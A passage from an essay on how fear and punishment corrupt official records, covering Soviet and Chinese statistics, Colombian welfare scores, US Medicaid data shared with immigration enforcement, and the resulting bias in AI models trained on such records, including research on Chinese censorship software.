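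Even so, 56.7 percent of those who stated a view said they were believers. Some believers presumably denied it, so the real share was presumably higher. If fear alone had determined the answers, fewer people would have made such a dangerous admission. The worst falsification happened after their answers reached Moscow.

The census counted 162 million people, which contradicted Stalin's claims and Soviet propaganda. The government kept the results secret and arrested the organisers within three months. In September *Pravda*, the party newspaper, published an official statement alleging "crude violations of the principles of statistical science" in the census, according to *The Lost Census* from Seventeen Moments in Soviet History. *The Failure of Demographic Statistics* reports that the authorities executed three successive heads of the statistical administration between 1937 and 1939.

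A new census in 1939 put the population at 170 million, partly through falsification, and Stalin announced the figure before he could have received the results. Two years of real population growth may explain some of the increase of 8 million over the first count. But any statistician who had seen what happened to the organisers of that count would have had reason to avoid reporting another disappointing figure.

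Citizens who wanted to stay out of the records had little success. Sautin, who headed the statistical directorate, described in *On Resistance Among Believers* a rumour in Novosibirsk, apparently during the 1939 count, that people without work would have to pay fines and that the authorities would banish children under 16. His office told census takers to treat evasion as a crime and to get an evader's details from neighbours or the village council. Under such rules, a person who evades the count still has an entry that looks like any other, but it contains what a neighbour believed or was willing to say.

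### Grain reports in the Great Leap Forward

In 1958 Mao Zedong launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialise China rapidly and move peasants into large communes. He had already made clear that he disapproved of caution. The party leader of Henan province lost his post for doubting such policies, while Ke Qingshi, an enthusiastic supporter, rose to the Politburo.

Local officials then began competing to report the largest harvest. On 8 June 1958, a commune in Henan claimed a record wheat yield of about 15 tonnes per hectare. By late September the claimed record was about 64 tonnes. For rice, officials in Guangdong claimed the equivalent of 450 tonnes per hectare. *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* (Fan, Xiong and Zhou, 2016) compares the 1958 reports of 22 provinces with their actual output. All 22 exaggerated, by between 13 percent in Jilin, where heavy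 industry mattered more than grain, and 308 percent in Shandong.

Leaders in Beijing knew the figures were too high and tried to correct them. In November 1958 Tan Zhenlin, the vice premier in charge of agriculture, discounted the local reports and gave Mao an estimate of 425 million tons, with a guaranteed minimum of 375 million. The actual harvest was about 200 million tons.

Even with a better estimate of the average exaggeration, Beijing would not have known where the grain was. If Tan had halved every report, he would have been exactly right about Sichuan, which had doubled its figure, but he would have credited Shandong with twice its real harvest and Jilin with little more than half of its own. This is Frankel and Kartik's problem of unequal gaming ability at the level of provinces, and the most honest officials lose the most from the correction.

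Beijing planned for 1959 on the assumption that it had more grain than it could use. The area sown with grain fell by about 10 percent, partly because Mao wanted to rest the land. The harvest fell by 15 percent, yet the state took more grain from the countryside than in 1958 (Fan and colleagues give the increase as 10 percent in one place and 14.5 percent in another). It also exported 4.16 million tons, more than in any other year of the 1950s or 1960s. Fan and colleagues estimate that the famine killed about 4 million people in 1959 and 10 million in 1960. Estimates of the total death toll range from 16.5 to 45 million.

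### Who knew about the famine

To find out where the information got lost, Fan and colleagues looked at what each level of government did with grain. Beijing decided how much to move out of each province. Provincial officials decided how much of the grain they collected to sell back to hungry villages. If both had known about the famine, they should have started to favour the worst-hit places at about the same time.

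Using provincial records for 1954 to 1966, the study finds that provinces with worse famines were already selling more grain back to their villages in 1959, if not earlier. Beijing did not start taking less grain from those provinces until 1961. Provincial officials therefore seem to have known about the hunger and used the grain they controlled to relieve it, while telling Beijing that all was well.

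This test infers what Beijing knew from what it did, but a government that knew about the famine and put factories and exports first would have acted in much the same way. Fan and colleagues reply that Beijing had cut its demands on flooded provinces in 1954 and 1956, and that letting peasants starve threatened Mao's own support. Beijing did receive a few reports of shortages in 1959, and it told the officials who had sent them to find a solution. Some months later the same officials reported that they had the problem under control, although it had become worse.

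Accurate figures may still have existed in the provinces. Xue Muqiao, who ran the national statistics bureau, advised provincial statisticians to report whatever pleased their local leaders and to keep the real numbers in case Beijing asked for them. But the government had cut off its other sources of bad news. Newspapers reported only successes. The state had banned private grain markets, so rising prices could not reveal a shortage. In 1959 Mao purged his defence minister, Peng Dehuai, for criticising the exaggeration. When news of mass deaths in one Henan prefecture reached Mao in October 1960, he sent his own bodyguards to their home villages to see what was happening.

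False reports were probably only part of the cause. Meng, Qian and Yared (2015), in *The Institutional Causes of China’s Great Famine, 1959-1961*, calculate that the countryside as a whole kept almost three times the food it needed to prevent mass deaths, so the disaster depended on who went short. Death rates were highest in the regions that grew the most grain per person. They explain this by a procurement system that set quotas in advance, took a larger share from productive regions, and could not adjust when a harvest failed. An invented example shows how this works, with amounts in kilograms per person:

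| | County A | County B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harvest | 400 | 300 |
| Quota (everything above 250) | 150 | 50 |
| Actual harvest, one-fifth lower | 320 | 240 |
| Left to eat | 170 | 190 |

The richer county ends up hungrier even though nobody has lied. If its officials had also inflated their harvest forecast to 450, the quota would have been 200, leaving its people with 120.

Meng and colleagues estimate that the rigid quotas account for 32 to 43 percent of the deaths. They also note that the central government blamed over-reporting by local leaders, an explanation that served its own interests. Fan and colleagues object that procurement followed the harvest in every year from 1954 to 1962 except 1959 and 1960, which suggests that the government had bad information in those two years. The two accounts are compatible, because an inflated report can lead to a quota that is too high, and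 a slow system can then fail to lower it. An authority that relies on scores can likewise believe a false figure, and it can leave itself no way to respond when someone corrects it.

### Children hidden from the one-child policy

China began to limit births in the early 1970s and adopted the goal of one child per family in 1979. Many rural areas later allowed a second child if the first was a girl. Parents who went over the limit faced heavy fines, so they had a strong motive to keep a child out of the records. Because the state was counting people to decide whom to punish, the birth limits are a much closer parallel to a compulsory visit than a grain quota is.

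In 1996 a farmer in northern Shaanxi introduced his three children to visiting researchers. He gave the names of the eldest, a girl, and the youngest, a boy, but he winked and called the middle girl the "non-existent one". The family had registered the first daughter but not the second, and later registered the boy as their second child.

Families in small villages could not hide a child from their neighbours, so concealing a birth required the cooperation of local officials. Their superiors set them birth quotas and considered the results when deciding promotions. Leaving births out of the report was much easier than enforcing the quota on angry families. It was also fairly safe, because leading officials usually moved to a new post every three to five years, while many of the missing children appeared in the records only in their teens or later, when they needed papers to attend secondary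 school or marry.

In 1991 the central government made local officials personally answerable for births above the quota. Goodkind (2011), in *Child Underreporting, Fertility, and Sex Ratio Imbalance in China*, notes that the same officials supplied the birth figures by which their superiors would judge them. Fines on parents also doubled, to two or three times a year's wages. Reported fertility promptly fell towards the level the policy called for.

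Later counts showed how much of this was false. Deaths and emigration can only make a group of children smaller over time, so if a later census finds more ten-year-olds than there were babies ten years before, the earlier one must have missed some. Goodkind, a demographer at the US Census Bureau, compared the censuses with one another and with projections of how many children there should have been:

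| Share of children missing from the count | Ages 0–4 | Ages 5–9 |
|---|---|---|
| China, 1990 (highest estimate) | 8.0% | 4.2% |
| China, 2000 | 19.1% | 11.9% |
| Average of 11 other Asian societies | 7.4% | 3.0% |

The last row matters because censuses miss small children everywhere, even where nobody punishes parents for having them. China's undercount in 1990 was close to the average. By 2000, its undercount of the youngest children was about 12 percentage points above the average, and that excess measures deliberate hiding better than the full 19 percent does.

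The 19 percent figure depends on an assumption about actual fertility in the 1990s, and other assumptions give 17 to 26 percent. School enrolments support the fertility figures that Goodkind used for the first half of the decade, and a large sample survey in 2005 found roughly as many extra children as his estimate implies. The demographer Yong Cai used that survey and a similar one from 1995 to argue that underreporting had hardly changed between 1990 and 2000. But he first scaled down the totals from both surveys, the 2005 total by about twice as much, and Goodkind argues convincingly that these adjustments were unwarranted.

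Other researchers attribute the rise to migration and weaker central control. If they were right, adults should have been undercounted too, since young adults migrate most, but the 2000 census shows no undercount of adults. The timing of the rise also suggests that the 1991 decree caused it.

### Why promises and corrections failed

Before the 1990 census, the authorities promised parents that they would not be punished for revealing an extra child. Some parents believed this and reported the child, but in some places the birth-planning authorities punished them anyway. The government gave similar assurances before the 2000 census, but Goodkind thinks parents were probably sceptical by then. One broken promise may be enough to undermine the kind of amnesty that Hutton and colleagues' algorithm relies on.

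The completeness of birth reporting also depended on who ran the survey. Surveys by the family-planning commission, which enforced the birth limits, consistently recorded births less completely than surveys by the national statistics bureau, which did not enforce them. The bureau's figures were worst in years with a full census or a large sample survey. One of several possible reasons Goodkind gives is that parents and officials expected a larger count to attract closer scrutiny. If so, the most expensive data were the least reliable because people thought their answers would have more serious consequences.

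The statistics bureau knew that people were hiding births and raised its published birth rates to compensate. Its corrections for the early 1990s seem to have been about right. Concealment peaked at about 17 percent of births in 1995, and the bureau appears to have assumed a similar rate for the rest of the decade, although Goodkind's preferred figures imply only about 7 percent. The bureau therefore corrected too much for concealment, whereas Tan Zhenlin had corrected too little for exaggeration in 1958. Both had to guess how dishonest people were in a particular year because neither had a way to find out in time.

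### How many of the missing girls were hidden

Families hid daughters more often than sons, which distorted another closely watched statistic. Without interference, about 106 boys are born for every 100 girls. China's reported ratio climbed well above that, mainly because parents used ultrasound scans to identify female fetuses and then had abortions, but partly because living girls were absent from the count. The children born in 1993 show the effect of hiding. Each figure below is the sex ratio at birth implied by counting the same children at a different age:

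| Year of count | Age of the children | Boys per 100 girls |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 | Newborn | 114.1 |
| 1995 | 2 | 119.7 |
| 2000 | 7 | 114.1 |
| 2005 | 12 | 112.7 |

The girls gradually came back into the statistics, though not nearly enough of them to bring the ratio down to 106.

Researchers still disagree about how many of the missing girls were hidden and how many were never born or died young. *China's Missing Girls* (Cai and Lavely, 2003) found that the 2000 census counted 12.8 million fewer females born since 1980 than normal sex ratios would produce. Fewer than a third of the girls missing from the 1990 census appeared in the 2000 census, which suggests that most of the rest had never been born or had died.

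Yaojiang Shi and John Kennedy, who had interviewed villagers and officials in Shaanxi for many years, later argued that hidden girls explained 73 percent of the shortage among children born between 1990 and 2010. They found that groups of people in their early twenties in 2010 contained at least 550,000 more women than earlier records could account for, and multiplied that number by 20 years of births to get 11 million. But those women had had two decades to appear in the records, and Shi and Kennedy applied the same figure to girls who were still small in 2010. They also subtracted the hidden girls from a shortage calculated with the 2010 census, which had already counted the older ones.

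After Cai criticised their work, Shi and Kennedy (2017) agreed in *Missing Girls, Indirect Measures and Critical Assumptions* that their estimate was too high. They now thought the number of hidden girls might be closer to 10 million than 15 million, apparently counting births since 1980, with a margin of error in the millions. The 2020 census gives some support to both sides. It found 108.9 men for every 100 women aged 20 to 40, far below the ratios officials had reported when most of these people were children, so millions of girls had probably been hidden. But there were still about 17.5 million more men than women in this age group, which means that millions more girls were probably missing.

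The case also shows that a false record can affect its users in different ways. A planner deciding how many primary schools to build would have built too few. A campaigner against sex-selective abortion would have overestimated how common it was. A birth-planning official relying on the reported fertility rate would have concluded that the 1991 decree was a great success.

### What carries over to automated systems

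In most of these cases, superiors punished people over numbers that those people reported themselves, and the superiors also had reasons to welcome good news. Khrushchev, for example, had promised more meat, and Mao an economic miracle. The Chinese birth figures come closest to showing how much punishment contributed to misreporting. Limits on births became somewhat stricter in the 1990s, but the bigger change was that officials could lose their jobs over the figures they reported, and the share of small children missing from the census more than doubled.

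Automation could remove much of the kind of falsification that did most damage in the Soviet Union and China. Software has no job to lose, and a service that phones Ruta and stores her answer directly bypasses the district officials who might have made it look better before passing it on. Satellites and sensors can do the same for harvests and factories. Automation would do much less about false reports that begin at home, as the Shaanxi family's did. Caseworkers also still write many of the records that models learn from, and the people who buy and run a system have careers that may depend on its results.

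Automation could also remove some informal safeguards that the old systems had. Chinese provincial officials lied to Beijing about the harvest but sold grain back to starving villages, because they could see the hunger and had some grain available. In an automated system, a score below the threshold triggers no help, whatever a local official can see, unless the rules let staff override it. Xue's statisticians could keep the real figures privately, but a model trained on false labels has no accurate figures to fall back on. This is one reason to ask whether AI would leave a dictator even worse informed.

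The biggest difference is that hidden distress may leave no trace that somebody eventually has to count. Historians could correct the Soviet and Chinese records because the truth did leave such traces. When reported meat did not exist, people went without it, and girls whose parents had hidden them grew up and needed school places and marriage certificates. But if Ruta recovers on her own or moves away, no later census will show that she was unwell in the year she told the city she was sleeping well.

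## Administrative records: altered eligibility data and avoided services

Historians could count some of China's hidden girls because the girls eventually needed school places. Researchers can often spot false data in a welfare programme sooner, because the agency keeps each family's answers and score, the interview date and the names of the staff who handled it. These records contain very little information about people who avoid the programme altogether. In this section, welfare means public benefits and services, including health insurance and child protection.

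### Colombia's poverty score

In the early 1990s Colombia introduced a proxy means test called SISBEN to decide who should receive social benefits. Interviewers went door to door in poorer neighbourhoods, and a formula turned each family's answers about housing, utilities, schooling and family members into a score from 0 (poorest) to 100. Urban families with a score of 47 or less qualified for subsidised health insurance. The central government supplied the questionnaire and the software, but each municipality ran the interviews and processed the data itself.

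Camacho and Conover (2011), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, found that local politicians used the system in two successive ways. At first, many residents thought an interview was enough to qualify, so some politicians arranged many interviews just before elections. Some time after July 1997, the central government explained the formula to municipal officials in a presentation and a pamphlet. From 1998 on, far more families scored at or just below the threshold of 47 than just above it, and the gap grew until 2003. Economists call this clustering on the favourable side of a threshold "bunching".

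Camacho and Conover's 2010 draft, which uses records on about 18 million people in towns and cities, tests several innocent explanations for the drop in the number of people scoring just above 47. The formula doesn't appear to have produced the drop by itself, since the roughly 16 billion possible combinations of answers are most common around a score of 50, with no sudden drop anywhere. A 1999 recession made many Colombians poorer, but it should have shifted scores in general rather than causing a sharp drop at one number. The economists also applied the formula to household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, in which nobody's benefits depended on the answers, and found no drop at 47.

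Families may have done some of the cheating, and there were stories of people hiding possessions or borrowing children for the interview, but most of the evidence implicates local governments. When the economists recalculated the scores from the recorded answers, most matched the official ones, and the recalculated scores also bunched at 47. So whoever cheated mostly falsified the answers and let the software calculate the score.

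One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people on a single day. They lived in different neighbourhoods, yet all had a score of 31, the same answers on schooling, earnings and possessions, and the same supervisor, coordinator and data-entry clerk. Across the country, about 415,000 people had suspiciously similar answers. Of these, 97 percent scored below the cut-off, compared with about half of those in the 1993 survey.

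Bunching was also larger where the previous mayoral election had been close, but only in the six months before a mayoral election. This fits politicians trading eligibility for votes better than it fits families lying on their own, since families had the same reason to lie at any time. Camacho and Conover do not rule out lying by families, though, and their statistics cannot show who changed any particular file.

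They estimate, in a "back of the envelope" calculation, that about three million people had their scores changed between 1994 and 2003, at a cost of about 7 percent of the health and social security budget. That is a third of the number who should have qualified according to the surveys. If all the people who should have qualified did, about one in four of those classed as eligible had an altered score.

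The money was not necessarily wasted, because some of these people may have needed help that the formula would have denied them. In those cases, the official who changed the file corrected a mistake. Researchers cannot tell from the records who was poor, because somebody falsified the answers that would show it.

Anyone training a model on such records could use the bunching as a warning. It indicates roughly how many scores near the cut-off are false, but not which ones. It also doesn't reveal scores that were falsified to well below the cut-off. For example, the 45,000 people with a score of 31 didn't contribute to the bunching at 47, and the economists found them only because their answers were identical.

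Colombia wrote a new questionnaire for the next round of interviews, which began in 2003, and kept the new formula secret. Officials no longer had a pamphlet, but Camacho and Conover cite research by Bottia and colleagues that documents manipulation by individuals in that round. Households can also cause bunching without officials' help. McConnell and Millán-Quijano (2024) found sizable bunching at a benefit threshold in the country of Georgia and studied how households there altered their own scores.

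### Mothers who hide hardship

People in Colombia wanted to be on the list, so every false claim left a file that somebody could examine. In the US, child protective services agencies investigate reports of abuse and neglect and can remove children from their homes, so parents who fear them would rather have no file. *Concealment and Constraint* (Fong, 2019) draws on interviews with poor mothers who feared being reported and therefore concealed hardship from doctors, schools and social workers.

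Many of the professionals whom struggling families would normally ask for help are legally required to report suspected maltreatment. A mother behind on her rent may know that the school counsellor could help her find a grant but could also report her. At least two-thirds of all reports come from such professionals, according to Fong's later study, *Getting Eyes in the Home*. She observed investigations in Connecticut and interviewed about 100 of the people involved, as she explains in the Council on Contemporary Families' *The Tool We Have*.

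The professionals in Connecticut often called the agency because a family needed help that they could not provide themselves, not because they thought a child was in immediate danger. Nationally, agencies do not substantiate the allegations for 83 percent of the children they investigate, and 95 percent of the children stay at home. But Fong found that the possibility of losing a child badly frightened mothers even when nobody expected it to happen. An investigation also strained their relationship with the service that had reported them and could make them wary of services in general after the case closed.

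Interviews like these can show why mothers hide things and from whom, but not how common hiding is. They may also miss some of what mothers hide. *Poor Mothers and Habits of Hiding* argues that poor mothers withhold information from researchers as well as from the authorities, which can make social research less reliable. A study that used interviews as its ground truth would then have the same gaps as the official records.

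### What a child-welfare model loses

The Allegheny Family Screening Tool produces a score only after someone calls the county's hotline about a child. The county's first version used records of a family's involvement with child welfare, the jail, juvenile probation, publicly funded treatment for mental illness and addiction, and public benefits. A family that pays for therapy through private insurance leaves no such treatment record.

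A mother cannot keep a county jail stay out of the database, but she can avoid telling a nurse that she has run out of food, or decide not to see a publicly funded therapist about her depression. Fong did her research outside Allegheny County, so it does not show how many mothers there do this. If many do, professionals will make fewer calls about families like theirs, and each call will turn up fewer records. Harm to their children may also go unnoticed and so never become a label.

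An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose the hotline receives calls about 1,000 families with one child each. In 300 of them the parents are in serious hardship, and 30 percent of the children will suffer harm bad enough for foster care. In the other 700, the figure is 5 percent. A model that uses a single feature, whether the county has a record of hardship, would learn these risks:

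| | Hardship on record | No hardship on record |
|---|---|---|
| All 300 families have a record | 30% | 5% |
| Half of them conceal their hardship | 30% | 9.4% |
| Half conceal it, and two-thirds of the harm to their children never comes to light | 30% | 5.9% |

In the second and third rows, 150 families conceal a real risk of 30 percent. In the second row, children with no hardship on record come to harm nearly twice as often as expected, which is a clue that something is wrong. This higher rate also leads the model to overestimate the risk for the 700 families with nothing to conceal. The clue almost disappears in the third row, where the model's predictions match its labels but the labels omit 30 children who came to harm.

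Of two mothers in the same trouble, the one who asked for help would then have a predicted risk of 30 percent, and the one who didn't would have a predicted risk of 5.9 percent. Mothers who learn that asking for help can raise their score will have a reason not to ask. Call screeners can make up for some of this because they hear what the caller alleges and don't have to follow the score.

Families who avoid services out of fear can also end up with old records and no new ones. Fong notes that information from investigations stays in state databases and is used in decisions about later reports, even when the agency did not substantiate the allegations. If a mother keeps away from services after an investigation, the old allegation stays on file but no record shows that she has since recovered, so her score may be too high. A county therefore cannot correct for missing records by raising the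 scores of everyone who rarely uses its services.

### Medicaid data and immigration enforcement

US states run Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes, under federal rules. When immigrants enrolled, the authorities explicitly told them that their information would not be used for immigration enforcement, as the Economic Policy Institute points out in *HHS shares personal information on Medicaid recipients with immigration enforcement agency*. The federal government abandoned that policy in 2025.

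The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS) signed an agreement that would give Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) the personal data of nearly 80 million patients. Fortune (2026), citing the news site 404 Media, describes ELITE, a Palantir tool that uses Medicaid data to help ICE find people to deport. It maps possible targets and gives each a "confidence score" for their current address. An address that someone supplied to get health insurance can therefore become an input to another agency's model.

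Twenty states sued, and on 12 August 2025 Judge Vince Chhabria temporarily blocked the sharing of their Medicaid data for immigration enforcement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump HHS Blocked From Providing Medicaid Data to ICE* (2025). He relaxed the ban that December. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025) allows ICE to receive the citizenship and immigration status, address, phone number, date of birth and Medicaid number of people who are in the country unlawfully, but bars the sharing of health records and of any data about citizens or lawful permanent residents.

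The order protects only the data of the 22 states that were then plaintiffs, which include California, New York and Illinois but not Texas or Florida.

Chhabria reasoned that federal law already entitled the immigration authorities to basic information of this kind. The assurance to patients had rested on a policy, which the agencies could change if they explained why. ICE had considered the interests of people who were in the country unlawfully and had relied on the old policy, and it decided that those interests deserved "little to no weight".

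The government soon broke the order's limits. In January 2026, CMS sent ICE a file on millions of people that included legal residents, and another on refugees in Minnesota that included US citizens. On 30 April, the government agreed to temporarily stop using the 22 states' data (Adlin, 2026, *Gov't Pauses Medicaid Data Use For ICE Amid Injunction Fight*). The judge paused the sharing in late May.

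LAist's *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir* (2026) covers the disclosure in July that CMS had accidentally sent ICE the file on millions of people a second time and that ICE had passed improperly shared data to Palantir. Palantir said it had purged the data. ICE also said it had deleted the file, but a broader search a day later found that half a dozen users still had copies. An ICE official said the agency could not be certain it had found every version.

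On 3 September Chhabria ruled that ICE may not have the Medicaid data of immigrants with valid visas, according to Becker's *California judge limits ICE access to Medicaid data*. He told the two sides to negotiate protection for other people with temporary permission to stay, including those who came to the country as children. Families deciding whether to enrol may care less about these distinctions than about the fact that ICE twice received a file that a court had forbidden.

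### How many people left because they were afraid

In a national survey by the health-policy organisation KFF and *The New York Times*, immigrants increasingly reported avoiding programmes that help with food, housing or health care because they did not want to draw attention to their own or a relative's immigration status. Parents were especially likely to report this, but even lawful residents and naturalised citizens did, according to KFF Health News' *Medi-Cal Immigrant Enrollment Is Dropping. Researchers Point to Trump’s Policies*. In another survey, 13 percent of likely undocumented immigrants said they avoided routine activities such as seeking medical care because of immigration enforcement. The true share could be higher, since people who fear the government may be less willing to answer surveys.

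In January 2024, California opened Medi-Cal, its Medicaid programme, to all low-income residents regardless of immigration status. Enrolment among immigrants without legal status then rose every month until July 2025. KFF Health News found that almost 100,000 of them left the programme between June and December 2025. Immigrants without legal status made up 11 percent of members but about a quarter of those who left.

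A research institute at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried to work out how much of the decline was due to fear. UCLA LPPI's *Medi-Cal Enrollment Declines Amid Heightened Immigration Enforcement in California* looked at the adults who had gained cover through the recent expansions, most of them undocumented. Their number fell by about 70,000 in the second half of 2025, from nearly 1.45 million. The institute first calculated how many would have left if this group had shrunk at the same rate as other adults on Medi-Cal. It then subtracted the people whom ICE had arrested and who might have been members:

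| Part of the decline | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| General trend among adults on Medi-Cal | 33,400 | 48% |
| Arrests | 13,700 | 20% |
| Remainder, possibly due to fear | 22,900 | 33% |

The remainder is about 1.6 percent of the original 1.45 million, and fear may not explain all of it. Some people may have earned too much to qualify, and the governor's May 2025 proposal to close the programme to new undocumented adults may have deterred others. The state attributes most of the decline to the return of eligibility checks it had suspended during the pandemic. Two researchers told KFF Health News that California had fully resumed those checks by mid-2024, so they would not explain a fall that began a year later.

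Other errors would make the estimate too low. Not everyone ICE arrested was on Medi-Cal, so the arrest figure is an upper limit on the number of enrollees arrested. The comparison group probably also includes citizens and legal residents with undocumented relatives. If some of them left Medi-Cal because they were afraid, the institute counted their departures as part of the general trend.

The figures also do not show whether people withdrew out of fear of data sharing, fear of raids or both, because ICE's monthly arrests in California more than tripled from June and the data agreement became public in July. However, the manager of a programme that helps mostly Indigenous Mexican farmworkers in Oxnard told KFF Health News that enrolment there had held steady, often because people needed care at once.

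### When the rules changed too

From January 2026, fear becomes even harder to isolate as a cause of falling Medi-Cal enrolment. Undocumented adults who apply after that date can get only emergency cover. Existing members can stay, but they may be unable to return if their cover lapses for more than 90 days (Health Consumer Alliance, 2026). KVPR's *When new California laws kicked in* (2026) reports that Medi-Cal enrolment began its sharpest decline on the day this freeze took effect.

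A freeze on new enrolment reduces the number of members even if nobody avoids the programme out of fear. Suppose that 3 percent of members leave each month, perhaps because they missed a form, and the same number join, so enrolment stays level. If the programme stops accepting anyone, enrolment falls by almost 9 percent in three months, although people are leaving at the same rate as before.

The California Health Care Foundation's *What Data Tell Us About 730,000 Californians Who Have Left Medi-Cal* (2026) reports that the number of undocumented members fell by 244,000, or 15 percent, between June 2025 and March 2026. This figure includes at least some of the freeze's effect, so it is not a count of the people driven away by fear.

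The decline among children is more telling, because the freeze applies only to people aged 19 and over. The number of undocumented children on Medi-Cal fell by 44,000, or 20 percent, a steeper fall than the overall one. Fear is a plausible reason, but some parents may have thought the freeze also applied to children, or let a child's coverage lapse along with their own, and some families may have left the state.

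A federal law also ended Medicaid eligibility for many legal immigrants, including refugees, on 1 October 2026. ABC News' *Trump's Medicaid cuts strip refugees and other legal immigrants* (2026) puts the number who lost coverage in the hundreds of thousands. The law removed these people from Medicaid; they did not withdraw. California will start charging undocumented adults a monthly premium in 2027, while its governor-elect, Becerra, wants to restore immigrants' coverage, according to KFF's *Proposed Executive Action to Restore Health Coverage for Immigrants in California* (2026). Each change will make it harder to tell from enrolment alone how afraid people are.

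Some of the largest numbers are projections. In November 2025 the federal government proposed a "public charge" rule under which using Medicaid could count against an immigrant who applies for permanent residence. KFF estimated that this could lead 1.3 to 4 million people to leave Medicaid or the related children's programme, including as many as 1.8 million children who are citizens. *US Poised To Boot Legal Immigrants From Medicaid* (Galewitz, Jones and Boyd-Barrett, 2026) reports a Congressional Budget Office projection that the October 2026 changes will leave 100,000 more immigrants uninsured by 2034 because they lose eligibility, not because they are afraid to enrol.

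### Why a missing record is harder to correct than a false one

Auditors can check a false answer against other evidence. Ruta told the city that she was sleeping well, but her file also shows a lost job and unpaid bills, and a second interviewer could visit a sample of people like her. Camacho and Conover could find the copied interviews in Colombia because the copies were in the database. If Ruta had never answered the phone, there would be no answer to check. Auditors cannot sample people who are missing from their list, and welfare-fraud models are applied only to claims.

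Statisticians can sometimes fill gaps by giving extra weight to the people who remain. This works if those people resemble the ones who left. Suppose that 1,000 people in a neighbourhood are entitled to insurance, that all of them have enrolled, and that 200 of them are ill. Then 400 leave out of fear. A statistician who scales the remaining 600 back up to 1,000 could get any of these results:

| Who leaves | Ill people among the 600 | Estimate for all 1,000 |
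|---|---|---|
| Ill and healthy people at the same rate | 120 | 200 |
| Healthy people at a higher rate | 180 | 300 |
| Ill people at a higher rate | 60 | 100 |

Only the first estimate is right, and we cannot tell from the insurance records which row applies. The experience of farmworkers in Oxnard suggests the second row, because people who needed care sought it despite their worries. But UCLA LPPI cites reports that after immigration enforcement increased, up to half of patients at some health organisations cancelled their appointments, so ill people stay away too. Statisticians call such data "missing not at random", meaning that whether a record exists depends on what it would have contained. The figure of 1,000 would also have to come from a source such as the census, which frightened people may avoid as well.

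Waiting for the fear to pass may not help much. During the first Trump administration, an earlier public charge rule led many families to give up benefits they were entitled to, and some kept avoiding them after courts blocked the rule and President Biden rescinded it. A new promise of confidentiality would have to persuade people who remember what happened to the last one. A model trained on records from those years would treat the reduced enrollment as normal.

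Agencies also tend to treat low use as low need. If the authorities in the last row of the table funded clinics according to recorded illness, this neighbourhood would get less than a third of what it received when everyone was enrolled, although just as many people were ill. Avoided services can also appear in a budget as savings. The Department of Homeland Security expects its proposed public charge rule to save federal and state governments almost $9 billion a year because people will leave benefit programmes or never join them.

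## Tests of AI trained on self-censored data

When an agency mistakes low use of its services for low need, someone who knows the neighbourhood can object. A model trained on the agency's records repeats the mistake in every score, and the usual tests don't reveal it. In this section, welfare means people's well-being. The main study of how self-censorship affects AI is about political posts in China, so only some of its findings are likely to apply when people hide distress.

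### Two groups in the wrong order

Suppose Ruta's city keeps records on two groups of residents. Group A has more distress than Group B, but far more of its members hide it because they are more afraid of a compulsory visit.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| In distress (ground truth) | 20% | 10% |
| Share of those in distress who hide it | 75% | 20% |
| Recorded as in distress | 5% | 8% |
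| What the records would show if half hid it in both groups | 10% | 5% |

A model trained on the actual records ranks B as the needier group. If the city makes all of its 1,000 visits in B, it reaches about 100 people in distress, whereas 1,000 visits in A would have reached 200.

The usual accuracy check would again find nothing wrong, because the model's predictions of 5 and 8 percent match the records exactly.

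As the last row shows, A would still have ranked first if both groups had hidden distress at the same rate. A has twice as much actual distress as B, so it ranks below B only when its distressed members admit their distress less than half as often as B's do. In B, 80 percent of those in distress admit it, so the order flips when fewer than 40 percent do in A. The 2020 surveys in China suggested a similar reversal between ethnic groups, if their list estimates are right.

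Collecting more records of the same kind makes the problem slightly worse, because more data reduce random noise, and in this example only random noise could have led the city to the right answer. With 100 people from each group, A would come out ahead by chance about one time in six. With 1,000 from each, that would happen about three times in a thousand, and with a million, practically never.

### Eddie Yang's study of Chinese censorship

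Eddie Yang, a political scientist at Purdue University, has studied how repression affects the software that censors use. By 2023 China had more than a billion internet users, too many for human reviewers to follow. *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law 2026) describes how platforms such as WeChat and Weibo turned to AI that scans posts and can remove them automatically. This software needs examples of dissent to learn which posts to remove, but people who fear punishment keep their dissent to themselves or disguise it with puns and words that sound like the forbidden ones. A government that represses speech more harshly therefore has less to train its software on.

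Yang called this the "Digital Dictator's Dilemma" in an early abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023). *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, a later version, calls it the "authoritarian data problem". Purdue University says the paper will appear in the *American Journal of Political Science*.

According to *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (Farrell, 2023), Yang's study started with 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese service similar to Twitter. Yang scored their political sensitivity with a model from a Chinese social media company, which Farrell does not name. This brought the experiment closer to real censorship than a model built in a university would have.

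Yang found that the AI censored less accurately where there was already more censorship and repression, and that the loss of accuracy was larger during political crises. Adding more posts from inside China made a negligible improvement, but adding posts from Chinese-language Twitter users discussing similar subjects improved accuracy significantly. Yang's abstracts and Farrell's account give the direction of these effects but not their size.

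The result for crises follows from Kuran's model, in which people who have hidden their views suddenly state them once enough others do. In calm times, the posts a censor judges come from the same cautious people who wrote the training data, so the missing examples do little harm. In a crisis, people write things that the software has rarely or never seen. Law's example is the protesters who held up blank sheets of paper against China's covid restrictions in 2022. A filter trained to spot forbidden phrases would miss this protest because the sheets had no words on them.

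The drop might also have occurred because a crisis brings new events, names and slogans. Any model trained on last year's posts would be less accurate on those, even if everyone had been honest last year. The Twitter result is better evidence that self-censorship caused the drop, because accuracy rose when Yang supplied some of the missing speech. This isn't conclusive either, since posts from a second platform might help simply by adding variety.

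Censors can also repair a gap quickly once they notice it. In September 2025, a live microphone at a military parade in Beijing caught Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin discussing organ transplants and the possibility of living to 150. Law reports that mentions of "150 years old" surged on Chinese platforms before the authorities suppressed them, and that one WeChat user's joke to a colleague about immortality never arrived. Years of training data could hardly have prepared the software for that joke, but officials can add a phrase to a list of banned terms within hours. They would find it harder to keep up with a crisis that produced hundreds of new phrases at once.

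### From censored posts to hidden distress

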